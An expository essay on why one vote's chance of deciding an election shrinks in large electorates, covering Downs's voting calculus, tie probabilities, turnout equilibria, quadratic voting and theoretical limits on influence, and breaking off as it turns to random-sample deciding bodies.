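# Why Individual Votes Lose Their Pull in Large Electorates, and the Case for Smaller Deciding Bodies

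## How the influence of one vote shrinks as the electorate grows

Any member of a five-person committee may well hold the deciding vote, but in a country of fifty million almost nobody ever does. Getting to the polling station still takes about as long as it would in a village, and the question on the ballot is no easier to understand. As the electorate grows, a person who votes only to affect the result therefore has less reason to vote or to study the question first.

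Theorists have drawn very different conclusions from this. Some look for a voting rule that would restore people's incentive. Others would hand the decision to a smaller body, either elected representatives or a random sample of voters chosen by lottery. Still others see no great problem, because those who vote may decide well enough, or because people vote for reasons that have little to do with influence. All of these positions depend on how fast the influence of one vote shrinks, and that rate varies enormously with what one assumes about the other voters.

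### Downs's comparison

The economist Anthony Downs gave the problem its modern form in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), though Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, trace the idea back at least to Hegel in 1821. In Downs's account a person votes if

pB > C.

Here B is the person's valuation, that is, what he or she would pay to have one option chosen over the other. C is the cost of voting: the time, trouble and money that go into casting a vote. And p is the pivot probability, the chance that the vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result given how everyone else voted. B counts only in proportion to p because in every other case the preferred option wins or loses whether or not this person turns up. (William Riker and Peter Ordeshook later added a term D for the value a person places on voting as a duty, but the problem comes from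 the other three.)

The expected gain from voting can be far smaller than the cost. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, consider someone who would gain $10,000 from a win and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. The expected gain is one cent, against a cost of perhaps $10. Usher (2011), in *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, calculates how high that chance must be for voting to be worthwhile. With the same $10,000 at stake and a cost of $20, it must exceed 1 in 500.

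C does not include the effort of finding out which option one prefers or which is better. This effort can easily exceed C, since reading up on a pension reform might take ten hours while voting takes half an hour. Even when C disappears, someone who votes out of habit or because the law requires it still has to decide whether to do the reading. The reading is useful only if it changes their vote and that change alters the result, so p affects the incentive to become informed as well as the incentive to vote.

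### If everyone else tosses a coin

The simplest way to calculate p is to suppose that n other people vote, with n even, and that each of them picks option X or option Y by tossing a fair coin. There are 2ⁿ equally likely ways for the votes to fall. The number of ways in which exactly half go to X is n!/((n/2)!)², so the chance of a tie is

T = n!/((n/2)!)² ÷ 2ⁿ.

Stirling's formula, k! ≈ √(2πk)(k/e)ᵏ, turns the first part into √(2/(πn)) × 2ⁿ. The powers of two cancel, which leaves

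T ≈ √(2/(πn)).

The chance of a tie is about 8% with 100 voters, 0.8% with 10,000, and 0.08% with 1,000,000. Making the electorate a hundred times larger cuts the chance of a tie by a factor of only ten.

A tie among the others does not hand the extra voter the whole election, though. The usual convention is that a coin toss breaks ties. If the others have tied, the voter's preferred option already has an even chance without any help, and one more vote raises that to certainty, a gain of one half. If the number of other votes is odd, what matters is the case where the preferred option is one vote behind. There the extra vote turns a certain defeat into a tie, and the gain is again one half. Usher points out that in a large electorate the two cases have practically the same probability, so in both

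p = T/2 ≈ 1/√(2πn).

If everyone else chooses between two options as if by fair coin toss, one vote has about a 1 in 25 chance of changing the result when there are a hundred other votes, 1 in 250 when there are ten thousand and 1 in 2,500 when there are a million. If voting costs $20, a voter in the largest of these electorates would have to value getting the preferred result at about $50,000 to break even.

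Published figures often leave out the factor of one half, so two authors' figures can differ by a factor of two without any disagreement between them. Whether the factor applies also depends on which choice is being considered. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, the philosopher Ord (2023) considers someone who will vote in any case and asks what difference it makes which side they vote for. If the others have tied, that choice settles the election, so the relevant probability is T. This comparison between sides is the right one for the information cost. With a million coin-tossing voters and a valuation of $1,000, research that was certain to reverse a mistaken vote would be worth about 80 cents.

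### What happens when one side is ahead

Real voters are not fair coins. Suppose instead that each of the others votes for X with probability q. The chance of a tie becomes

T ≈ √(2/(πn)) × (4q(1 − q))^(n/2).

At q = 0.5 the second factor equals 1 and the earlier result is unchanged. At q = 0.51 the expression in the bracket is 0.9996. With a million voters, this is raised to the power of 500,000, which reduces the chance of a tie to about 10⁻⁹⁰. Usher takes this figure from a 1975 calculation by Nathaniel Beck and explains that the expected number of votes for X is 510,000 with a standard deviation of only 500, so a tie is 20 standard deviations from the expected result. He adds that at such odds even the entire national income of the world would not make voting worthwhile.

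The philosopher Jason Brennan used the same formula in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). The version that Barnett (2020) quotes in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* assumes that a candidate's victory is worth $33 billion to the common good, that 122,293,322 people vote, as in the 2004 US presidential election, and that each is 50.5% likely to support her. The expected value of one vote for her is then $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰.

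These numbers assume that somebody knows q exactly. If a million people each independently have a 51% chance of voting for X, the result will land between 50.9% and 51.1% about nineteen times in twenty. No pollster can forecast an election to within a tenth of a percentage point. The formula gives a negligible chance of a tie because setting q at exactly 51% already rules out almost every result near 50%.

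What if the forecaster admits to not knowing q? I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer worked this out in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981), in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*, arrived at the same result independently. Let f be the probability density that describes one's beliefs about q, so that f(½) measures how seriously one takes the possibility of an evenly split electorate. For large n,

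p ≈ f(½)/(2n).

Now p falls in inverse proportion to n. This is faster than with fair coins, where p falls in inverse proportion to the square root of n, but much slower than under a known majority.

An example shows where the 1/n comes from. Suppose the share for X is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%. The density is then 1/0.10 = 10 across that range, so the chance of a tie is 10/n and p is 5/n. With a million other voters, X could get anywhere between 450,000 and 550,000 votes. That makes about 100,000 possible totals, all about equally likely, and exactly one is a tie. The chance of a tie is therefore 1 in 100,000, and p is 1 in 200,000. Doubling the electorate doubles the number of possible totals, but still only one of them is a tie, so p halves.

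| Other votes | p if each is a fair coin | p with a known 51% majority | p if the share is anywhere from 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 29 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 1,850 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 200,000 |

(The 5/n rule only holds for large n. In the row for 100 votes, the luck of the draw matters about as much as the uncertainty about q.)

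With 10,000 votes, the estimated chance that one vote decides the election is about the same whether we assume that a candidate's support is exactly 51% or only that it lies between 45% and 55%. With a million votes, the two estimates differ by 85 orders of magnitude. This explains how intelligent people could argue for decades about whether a vote in a national election has a small chance of mattering or no chance at all.

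The argument became heated. Brennan (2012), in *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, complained that the statistician Andrew Gelman called users of the known-majority formula innumerate without showing where they went wrong, and noted that Gelman held the minority position. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability*, still attributed the 10⁻⁹⁰ figures partly to innumeracy, and suspected that people who believe them tend not to be strong supporters of democracy.

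Ord derives a lower bound on T, the probability of a tie, that needs very little data. His one substantive assumption is that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. At least one side of the 50% mark then has no peak, so on that side the probability never falls as the vote share approaches 50%. With n voters, that side has about n/2 possible totals, and their combined probability is at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as the average total on that side, so T is at least 2u/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 5n.

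When the outcome is not in doubt, the chance that one vote decides an election can fall far below one in the number of voters. In Gelman's example of California, fewer than about 20 million people vote, but the chance of a tied presidential vote is far below 1 in 20 million because nobody doubts who will win the state.

It can also fail when the forecast has two peaks. Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, describe a candidate whom the polls put at 52%, in an electorate with one group that pollsters find hard to reach. Either the pollsters have corrected for that group, and she gets about 52%, or they have not, and she gets about 48%. In both cases a result near 50% is unlikely. Liron and Enoch think such situations are fairly common but offer no evidence of how often they arise. This is a good objection to any particular floor, but it is much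 weaker against the rate of decline, because a dip in the forecast at 50% makes f(½) smaller, but f(½) is still divided by n.

### Estimates from real elections

Election records can help settle which assumption is closest to the truth. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, counted the votes in past US elections that went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. These made up one in 89,000 votes in elections to Congress and one in 15,000 in elections to state legislatures. According to Kaplow and Kominers, the data covered roughly 17,000 contests for the House of Representatives and 40,000 state contests. About 110,000 people voted in a typical House race. In the state races, the median was about 14,000 votes and the mean about 24,000.

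In both kinds of election, the frequency was close to one divided by the number of votes. For 110,000 voters, the fair-coin formula gives a tie about once in 400 elections, which is some two hundred times too often. A known 51% majority gives less than one in a trillion, and on that assumption a sample of this size should contain no such votes. Mulligan and Hunter also found that one-vote margins become rarer as elections get larger. There is less evidence for very large electorates because close results in them are so rare. Ord mentions one from the Australian state of Victoria in 1985, when a single vote in one province decided control of the upper house in an election with 2,461,708 voters. In small electorates, ties are normal. Ohio had 18 in local contests in November 2021 alone, according to *The Power of One Vote*, from the Center for American Progress.

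The chance that one vote decides a US presidential election has to be estimated from a forecast, because counting past ties is impractical. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, made such an estimate a week before the 2008 election. Each state has a number of votes in the electoral college that chooses the president, so they multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if the state was necessary. The average was 1 in 60 million. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million, and Kaplow and Kominers note that in a number of states it was below 1 in a billion. Roughly 130 million people voted, so the average was about twice 1/n, where n is the number of voters.

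Ord, drawing on earlier work by Gelman and others, argues that recounts only spread out the effect of a single vote. This answers the common objection that one vote never decides anything because officials recount close results and courts may get involved. Across a band of close results, one more vote slightly improves the chance of avoiding a recount, getting one, or winning it. Together, these small improvements are worth about as much as the chance of breaking an exact tie would be without recounts. Recounts can still shift the numbers somewhat, and Mulligan and Hunter list them among the factors that determine how often a pivotal vote occurs.

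If voting costs $10, and without the halving for ties, these estimates imply under Downs's comparison that a person would need to value their candidate's victory at $150,000 to justify voting in a state legislative race, $890,000 in a congressional race and $600 million in the 2008 presidential election. Very few people have that much personally at stake.

### How many people vote if everyone reasons this way

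The estimates so far take the number of voters as given. But if p is too small to justify voting, people should stay at home, which raises p for those who still vote. If nobody else voted, a single vote would raise its option's chance of winning from one half to certainty. The question is therefore where turnout settles in equilibrium, when nobody would gain by changing only their own choice.

Suppose that support is evenly divided, that everyone has the same B and C, and that each person votes with some small probability. The number of votes then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many events occur when a great many people each have a small chance of producing one. Call its mean m. For someone deciding whether to vote, the chance that the others tie is about 1/√(2πm), and the chance that the preferred option is one vote behind is about the same. A vote is worth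 half a win in each case, so the total gain in the chance of winning is

1/√(2πm).

In equilibrium people must be indifferent between voting and staying at home. If voting were clearly worthwhile more of them would do it, and if it clearly were not, fewer would. The gain must therefore equal C/B, which gives

m = 1/(2π(C/B)²).

With C = $10 and B = $1,000, m is about 1,600. If only 400 people were expected to vote, a vote would be worth about $20, and more people would decide to vote. If 5,000 were expected, a vote would be worth less than $6, and some would decide not to.

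The size of the electorate appears nowhere in this formula. About 1,600 people vote if 100,000 are entitled to, which is a turnout of 1.6%, and about 1,600 vote if 100 million are entitled to, which is a turnout of 0.0016%. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2016), in *Assessment Voting in Large Electorates*, derive the exact form of this condition and describe the ceiling on the absolute number of voters as a standard prediction of research on costly voting. It does not depend on evenly divided support either. When one option is more popular, its supporters vote at a lower rate, and in equilibrium the two sides expect equal numbers of votes. (Whether that does any harm to the result is a separate question.)

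The ceiling is very sensitive to the ratio of cost to valuation because the formula squares that ratio. Raising B to $10,000 increases m a hundredfold, to about 160,000. Everybody would then vote in the electorate of 100,000, but turnout in the electorate of 100 million would still be only 0.16%.

Uncertainty about the majority changes the ceiling on the number of voters but does not remove it. If the share is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, the gain from voting is about 5/m, and with the same C and B only about 500 people vote. *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt 2012) presents a model with this kind of uncertainty as a solution to the whole puzzle, and its numbers look much better at first. In its example, a region has 100,000 people and polls put the leading candidate's support between 57% and 62%. Turnout exceeds 50% if people are willing to vote for a 1-in-2,500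 chance of changing the outcome.

Myatt's rule of thumb is that the turnout rate equals B/C divided by the product of the population and the width of the polling interval. Here B is the benefit of changing the result and C is the cost of voting. The number of voters is therefore again a constant that depends only on B/C and the quality of the polls. For turnout to stay at 50% among a million people, they must be willing to vote for a 1 in 25,000 chance of changing the result. If voting costs $5, they must value changing the result at $125,000. Myatt reaches that figure by assuming that people care a little about how the result affects everyone else, so B grows with the population. High turnout is compatible with Downs's comparison if B grows this way, but the model does not solve the problem for people whose stakes stay the same size.

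This analysis assumes that everyone faces the same cost of voting, which is false. The political scientists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal dropped that assumption and overturned a more hopeful result of their own. In *A strategic calculus of voting* (1983), they had assumed that people know one another's preferences and costs, and had found equilibria with high turnout even when the costs are very high. In one of these, the number of voters is about twice the size of the minority, even though the cost of voting is nearly 37% of B. Roughly, the whole minority votes and just enough of the majority votes to match it, so the race stays close and each vote keeps its value.

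High-turnout equilibria require people to know a great deal about one another. They disappeared when Palfrey and Rosenthal (1985), in *Voter Participation and Strategic Uncertainty*, made preferences and costs private. In this model, each person votes only if his or her own cost is below pB, the probability that one vote is decisive times the benefit of winning. As the electorate grows, p falls and the threshold falls with it. In the limit, the only people who still vote are those whose net cost is negligible, or negative because they get something out of the act itself.

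The ceiling is less rigid when costs vary from person to person. Suppose costs are spread evenly between $0 and $20, so that the average is still $10, and keep B at $1,000 and support evenly divided. In an electorate of 100,000, everyone whose cost is below about $3.20 votes, and turnout is close to 16%. In an electorate of 100 million, the threshold drops to about 32 cents and turnout to 1.6%. About 1.6 million people still vote, a thousand times as many as with a uniform cost, because a larger electorate contains more people who can vote at almost no cost. But the share that votes keeps shrinking as the electorate grows, and in the model it approaches zero.

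Actual turnout looks nothing like this, a mismatch known as the paradox of not voting (Feddersen, 2004, *Rational Choice Theory and the Paradox of Not Voting*). Kaplow and Kominers add that once large numbers of people vote because they find the act itself worth the trouble, p falls to almost nothing for everybody else, so people who would vote only to influence the result have no reason to do so.

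## The view that no voting rule can restore the incentive

If people in a large electorate stay at home because one vote counts for so little, changing the voting rule will not give the typical person much more reason to vote. Ordinary voting gives one vote each to someone who would pay $10 for a result and someone who would pay $10,000. A rule that gave the second person more weight might also give that person a reason to turn up. The best-developed rule of this kind is quadratic voting, under which people buy as many votes as they like and pay the square of the number bought. It counts strong preferences more heavily than weak ones, but in a large electorate it gives the typical person no more reason to take part than ordinary voting does. A general argument shows that other rules cannot do much better.

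### How quadratic voting works

One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9, so the second vote adds $3, the third adds $5, and so on. Suppose each vote has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the result, and a person values changing it at $1,000. Each vote is then worth $10 to that person, who buys the fifth vote for $9 but not the sixth for $11. Someone who values it at $2,000 buys ten.

More generally, let p be the pivot probability of one bought vote, B the valuation and v the number of votes bought. As long as v is too small to affect p, the votes are worth pBv and cost v². One more vote adds pB to the expected gain and about 2v to the bill. The best number of votes makes the two equal:

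pB = 2v, so v = pB/2.

This is the first-order condition for the buyer's problem. If p is the same for everybody, everybody buys votes in proportion to their valuation, and the option with the larger total valuation wins. Economists call that result efficient. (The organisers hand the money back, for instance by giving each person an equal share of what the others paid. Nobody's refund depends on their own purchases, so it does not affect how many votes they buy.)

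The argument works only for a quadratic price. Buyers keep buying votes until the last one costs pB, so for votes to rise in proportion to B, the cost of the last vote must rise in proportion to the number of votes. Only a quadratic price has that property. Lalley and Weyl (2015) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that any other price picks the wrong option for some set of valuations. If v votes cost v³, for example, purchases rise only with the square root of the valuation, so three people who would each pay $100 for X outvote one person who would pay $400 for Y, by 30 to 20. If v votes cost v^1.5, purchases rise with the square of the valuation, and the person who would pay $400 wins even against fifteen people who would each pay $100. As the price gets steeper, the rule moves towards one person, one vote, and as the price gets closer to a flat rate per vote, the rule moves towards dictatorship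 by whoever cares most.

All this assumes that p is the same for everybody, which is not quite true, because a large purchase of votes changes the odds of a close result. Lalley and Weyl (2018) drop that assumption in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*. In their model, N people draw their valuations independently from one bounded distribution. Everyone knows the distribution and their own valuation, but not anyone else's. A very close vote gives each side a partial victory, which mainly keeps the mathematics manageable but could also represent recounts or coalition bargaining.

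They measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, where the option with the larger total valuation always wins, to 1, where it always loses. They prove that inefficiency goes to zero as N grows, in every equilibrium in which people with the same valuation buy the same number of votes. But as Kaplow and Kominers point out, the main papers on quadratic voting assume that everyone takes part.

### What taking part is worth in a balanced electorate

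Count valuations in favour of X as positive and valuations in favour of Y as negative. Suppose that they average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, and that everyone buys β votes per dollar of valuation. The net vote total then has a standard deviation of βσ√N. In a large electorate it follows a bell curve, and the chance that one extra vote tips the result is

p = 1/(βσ√(2πN)).

From the first-order condition, β = p/2. Putting the two together gives β² = 1/(2σ√(2πN)), so a person with valuation B spends

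v² = B²/(2σ√(2πN)).

The amount spent falls as 1/√N, and the number of votes bought, which is its square root, falls as N^(-1/4). Lalley and Weyl prove that equilibrium purchases approach this pattern as N grows. The number of votes falls slowly because, when everybody else buys fewer, the totals stay closer together and each vote is more likely to change the outcome.

The votes are worth pBv to the person who buys them. Since pB = 2v, they are worth 2v². They cost v², so the net gain from taking part is also v². The table shows the result for a person with a valuation of $1,000 in an electorate where the standard deviation is also $1,000. The column for ordinary voting uses the earlier fair-coin formula.

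| People taking part | Chance that the person's votes change the result | Votes bought | Net gain under quadratic voting | Gain under ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 4.5 | $20 | $40 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250 | 1.4 | $2 | $4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.45 | $0.20 | $0.40 |

Quadratic voting gives this person the same influence as an ordinary ballot but charges half of what that influence is worth. If taking part costs $10 in time and trouble, it is worthwhile only if fewer than about 400 people vote, compared with about 1,600 under ordinary voting. The incentive to become informed is no stronger, because in the electorate of a million, research certain to reverse a mistaken purchase would be worth about 80 cents under either system.

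People with strong preferences do gain from the change. In the electorate of a million, someone with a valuation of $10,000 buys 4.5 votes and gains a net $20, compared with $4 under ordinary voting. Someone with a valuation of $100 gains a fifth of a cent instead of four cents. The change benefits only people whose valuations exceed twice the standard deviation, about one person in twenty if valuations follow a bell curve.

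### When one side is ahead

An average valuation of exactly zero is a special case. Lalley and Weyl find that people still buy votes when the average favours X, because if everyone stopped, somebody would buy the election. The earlier formula for ordinary voting with a known majority suggests instead that the chance of a tie should collapse and that people should stop buying votes altogether.

Suppose that the average valuation is $100 in favour of X and that the most intense opponents would pay $10,000 for Y. If X's lead were only 50 votes, anyone who would pay more than about $2,600 for Y could buy 51 votes and win alone. A large electorate contains many such people, so X's supporters would have good reason to buy more votes. If the lead were 200 votes, overturning it would cost about $40,000 and nobody would try. X's supporters would then buy fewer votes, because there would be no prospect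 of a close result.

The lead settles at around 100 votes, which costs about $10,000 to overturn. Only someone at the very edge of the distribution would pay that. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist, and the probability that the electorate contains one is of order 1/N. Everybody else buys votes only because of this small risk.

The lead stays at about 100 votes whatever the size of the electorate, so purchases per person fall as 1/N and the net gain from taking part falls as 1/N². In this example, a supporter who values the outcome at $1,000 buys a tenth of a vote for one cent if 10,000 people take part. If a million take part, the same supporter buys a thousandth of a vote, for a net gain of one ten-thousandth of a cent.

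Y wins only if an extremist turns up, so inefficiency also falls as 1/N, a rate Lalley and Weyl prove. For the balanced case, they prove that inefficiency vanishes but only conjecture how fast. They illustrate this case with a balanced version of California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, estimating inefficiency at 4.5% in a community of 101 people and 0.0045% in a city of 100,001.

Both cases assume that everyone knows the average valuation. If it is instead equally likely to be anywhere from $100 in favour of X to $100 in favour of Y, the net gain is about B²/(400N). For a valuation of $1,000, that is 25 cents among 10,000 people and a quarter of a cent among a million. The gain falls as 1/N, just as it does under ordinary voting when nobody knows which side is ahead.

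Adding more options does not restore the incentive. In *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) design a version of quadratic voting for any number of options, in which people can also buy votes against an option. As the group grows, the probability of choosing the option with the largest total valuation tends to one, while each person's payment and effect on the result tend to zero. They count the vanishing payments as an advantage, since people with little money can still take part. But the payments vanish because each person's influence vanishes, which also removes the reason to take part. They also warn that the result need not hold in small groups or when people's preferences are correlated, and that the mechanism is open to collusion.

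### Who would choose to take part

Kaplow and Kominers return to the person with $10,000 at stake and a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote, for whom an ordinary vote was worth one cent. Under quadratic voting, if each vote bought has the same chance of being decisive, this person does best to buy 0.005 votes, which cost $0.000025 and bring a net gain of the same amount. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a civic-minded citizen who goes to $10 worth of trouble to reach the polling station and then spends one four-hundredth of a cent by credit card.

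Kaplow and Kominers acknowledge that the one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, because p depends on how many votes everyone else buys. The figure is about right for a race with a clear favourite, such as the lopsided example above, where p is 1 in 500,000 with a million voters. In the balanced electorate of the same size, p is about 1 in 1,100, and the same person would gain $20 instead of a tiny fraction of a cent. So quadratic voting could bring some people with intense preferences to the polls when the race is close, but they would be a small part of the electorate.

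That leads to a second problem. Suppose that people take part only when their net gain exceeds their cost, that costs are unrelated to preferences, and that some people have costs very close to zero. In a large electorate, the share of people who take part is then proportional to the net gain, p²B²/4, and so to the square of their valuation, B. Each participant buys pB/2 votes. Kaplow and Kominers multiply this number by the share who take part and find that the votes cast by people with a given valuation rise with the cube of that valuation.

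For example, suppose 20,000 people each value X at $100 and 1,000 people each value Y at $1,000. X's total is $2 million and Y's is $1 million, so X would win by two to one if everyone took part. When participation is voluntary, each supporter of Y is a hundred times as likely to take part and buys ten times as many votes, so Y wins by fifty to one.

Under ordinary voting, the same reasoning makes turnout proportional to intensity. This is how John Ledyard showed that voluntary voting, when it takes time or effort, may choose the option with the larger total valuation. So if people vote out of self-interest, quadratic pricing distorts an outcome that one person, one vote gets right. Kaplow and Kominers find this interesting but of little practical importance, because they think hardly anyone votes out of self-interest in a large election.

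Refunds could reward people for taking part if the organisers paid them only to participants. But the refunds come out of what people spend on votes. In the balanced example, the average person spends about as much as the person in the table, so the average refund would be $20 among a hundred people and 20 cents among a million. That refund would raise the typical net gain to the value of an ordinary vote.

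### Voters who misjudge their influence or enjoy voting

Many people vote in large elections, so most of them must have some reason other than a correct estimate of their influence. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, argues that quadratic voting can still work well for such people. He considers voters who overestimate their chance of changing the result, and voters who get direct satisfaction from each vote they buy. In a balanced electorate, both kinds buy votes in proportion to their valuation multiplied by a personal factor, so some buy too many votes and some too few. If the factor is unrelated to which option people prefer and how strongly, supporters of both options make the same errors on average.

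When one side is ahead, such voters can even improve the result. They buy more votes than they would on a correct estimate, so an extremist finds it harder to overturn the lead. Weyl works through a case in which a few people have very large valuations, roughly as a few people have very large incomes. With accurate voters, inefficiency falls as 1/√N. It falls as N^(-7/5) if people's estimate of their influence shrinks only with the cube root of the true chance. He chose the cube root because it is roughly what it would take to make someone with $5,000 at stake spend $10 on voting for president. (The cube root of 1 in 60 million, the average chance that Gelman and colleagues estimated for 2008, is about 1 in 390, and a 1 in 390 chance of $5,000 is worth about $13.)

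In a balanced electorate the errors do lasting damage. Let s be the standard deviation of the personal factor, whose average is 1. Weyl calculates that as the electorate grows, inefficiency approaches

½ − 1/(2√(1 + s²)).

He compares this with ordinary majority voting when everyone votes. Majority voting has an inefficiency of about 10% if valuations follow a bell curve, 24% in a balanced version of the California example, and 43% in a version where a few people have enormous valuations. By his formula, quadratic voting does better as long as s is below about 0.75, 1.6 and 7 respectively. (Weyl gives the thresholds as 57%, 270% and 5000% and describes them as standard deviations, but they fit his formula only as variances.)

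The first threshold is not very high. If s is 1, inefficiency is about 15%, and an ordinary majority vote would do better if valuations followed a bell curve. Weyl has a more favourable result for voters who care about their share of all the votes cast, for example because newspapers will report it. For them, inefficiency is at most s²/(4√N), which is 0.25% in a town of 10,000 if s is 1.

Weyl proves none of these results rigorously and relies on approximations. He calls a result a claim if he is at least 90% confident in it, and a conjecture if he is about 75% confident. The results about misjudged influence and about satisfaction from voting are claims. His analysis of the case where nobody knows the distribution of valuations rests on a conjecture, and inefficiency never exceeds 5% in his examples of that case.

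Lalley and Weyl cite some experimental support from a laboratory experiment by Goeree and Zhang and a field experiment by Cárdenas and colleagues. People bought more votes than the theory predicts, but on average they still bought them in proportion to their valuations. This is good evidence about how people buy votes once they take part, but much weaker evidence about who would turn out for a national referendum.

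Much depends on whether the personal factor is unrelated to preferences. If supporters of Y enjoy expressing themselves twice as much as supporters of X do, every dollar of valuation for Y counts double. Weyl grants that a correlation would probably cause lasting inefficiency but does not think it realistic. Kaplow and Kominers expect group loyalties and social pressure to dominate. They also suspect that many people would simply pay a dollar for one vote, which would make the result look much like one person, one vote. In their example, one such person would count as much as two hundred people who had each calculated that they should buy 0.005 votes. The effect would be milder in a close race, where the typical person in an electorate of a million already buys nearly half a vote.

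Collusion is another way to gain influence. Each member of a colluding group of N people buys N times as many votes as they would alone, because each vote benefits the whole group. Weyl estimates that three to seven people with the most intense preferences could distort a vote of the whole Californian electorate if nobody expected them to collude. If everyone knew that such a group might exist, others would buy more votes in response, and the group would need roughly a thousand members.

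Even if Weyl is right about all of this, people's reason to vote comes from misjudging their influence or from the satisfaction of voting, and either would bring them to an ordinary ballot as well. His argument is a good reason to think that quadratic voting might produce good decisions among people who are voting anyway, but it does not give a reason to vote to someone who judges their influence correctly and gets no pleasure from voting.

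### A limit on every rule

No cleverer rule would succeed where quadratic voting fails. This is easiest to see in the earlier case of N people who each choose X or Y by tossing a fair coin, but now with any rule allowed for turning their votes into a result. A person's influence is the difference that voting for X instead of Y makes to X's chance of winning.

If each voter chooses between X and Y by flipping a fair coin, and both votes and the result are scored as +1 for X and −1 for Y, a person's influence equals the average product of their vote and the result. That product is +1 when the vote matches the result and −1 when it does not. Total influence across all voters is therefore the expected number who voted for the winner minus the expected number who voted for the loser. Simple majority always sides with the larger group, so no other rule can make that difference larger.

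*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) contains this result and gives the maximum total influence as about √(2N/π). For a million coin-tossing voters, this is about 800, which is also the winner's average lead in votes. Average influence is therefore at most 800 in a million, or 1 in 1,250, the same as the chance of a tie under ordinary voting. A different rule can give some voters more influence than this, but only by giving others less. Cerf (2024), in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function*, gives an elementary proof that average influence is still at most of order 1/√N when the coins are biased, for any rule under which an extra vote for an option never hurts it.

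*Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 1996) extends the limit to rules that let people do much more than choose between two sides, such as buy votes or state valuations. People can send any kind of message, and the rule can use the messages in any way. Simple majority still gives the most influence, and average influence still has a ceiling of order 1/√N. The theorem covers both quadratic voting and the Clarke mechanism, under which people state their valuations and pay only if their statement changed the result. Lalley and Weyl themselves cite it as a reason why p must go to zero.

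The theorem requires some noise in each person's behaviour, meaning that nobody else can predict it with certainty. Without noise, a rule could make everyone decisive. Suppose a proposal needs the consent of all 1,000 members of a club, and everyone is certain to consent. Each member can then block it single-handedly. But if each has a 1% chance of refusing, one member's refusal changes the outcome only when the other 999 all consent, which happens about once in 23,000 votes. The assumption is mild, because nobody in a large electorate knows everyone else's preferences.

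The noise must also be independent from person to person, at least after accounting for any shared news. Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, show that independence between every pair of people is enough. If everyone's votes moved together, each person's vote would predict the result perfectly and the theorem would fail.

They also explain why influence has to be measured in advance. Consider a rule under which X wins if the number of votes for X is even. Afterwards, every voter can say that their vote decided the result. But before the vote, if everyone else decides by tossing a coin, X's chance of winning is one half whatever any one voter does, so nobody has a reason to prefer one vote to the other.

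If a person's valuation stays the same as the electorate grows, the theorem limits their influence and therefore their expected gain from changing the result. It does not rule out other rewards. A government can pay people to vote or fine them for not voting, though that does not increase their incentive to become informed. Economists have also designed schemes that reward people for correctly predicting what others will report. Weyl dismisses these as impractical because the designer needs very precise knowledge of people's preferences and beliefs, and because people can settle into many different patterns of reporting.

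The same loss of influence makes it hard for large groups to pay for something they will share. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement, when each person's valuation is private and independent of the others'. As the group grows, the probability that it approves a worthwhile project goes to zero. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

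Suppose a bridge costs $50 per head in a town where residents value it at anywhere from nothing to $200, with an average of $100. Someone who would pay $200 can claim to value it at nothing. That claim might stop the project in a small group, but in a large one it makes almost no difference to whether the bridge gets built. Residents therefore have little reason to admit to more, and the contributions never cover the cost. Builders who can keep non-payers off the bridge can do better, but nobody can be excluded from the result of an election. Voting avoids this failure by binding the losers to the result, but each person still has very little effect on it.

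The number of people who can have a given amount of influence is also limited. Becker (2011) derives the limit in *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* by splitting up the variance of the result. A result that is either a win or a loss has a variance of at most ¼. If each person chooses as if by tossing a fair coin, a person with influence ε contributes ε²/4 to this variance. Because people act independently, their contributions cannot add up to more than the total, so at most 1/ε² people can have influence ε.

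For an influence of one percentage point, the maximum is 10,000 people, whether the electorate has a hundred thousand members or a hundred million. With other kinds of noise the number changes but still does not depend on N. Gradwohl and colleagues show that fewer than 2/(rε²) people can have a probability above r of doing something that shifts the chance of winning by more than ε. (The extremists in quadratic voting fit within this limit because r is so small for them: each person has only about a 1 in N² chance of being one.)

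Gradwohl and colleagues also point out that a majority vote among only some of the people comes close to the maximum. If each vote is a fair coin flip, a majority vote among about 6,400 people gives each of them an influence of one percentage point and everyone else none.

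## The view that a random sample should decide

If a lottery picks the few thousand people who vote, everyone has the same chance of being chosen, and the group's preferences will usually resemble the country's. Its members work out what they want and decide for everyone, so the millions outside the group don't need to vote or study the question.

The obvious worry is sampling error, the risk that a random sample prefers a different option from the whole electorate.

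### How often a sample gets the majority wrong

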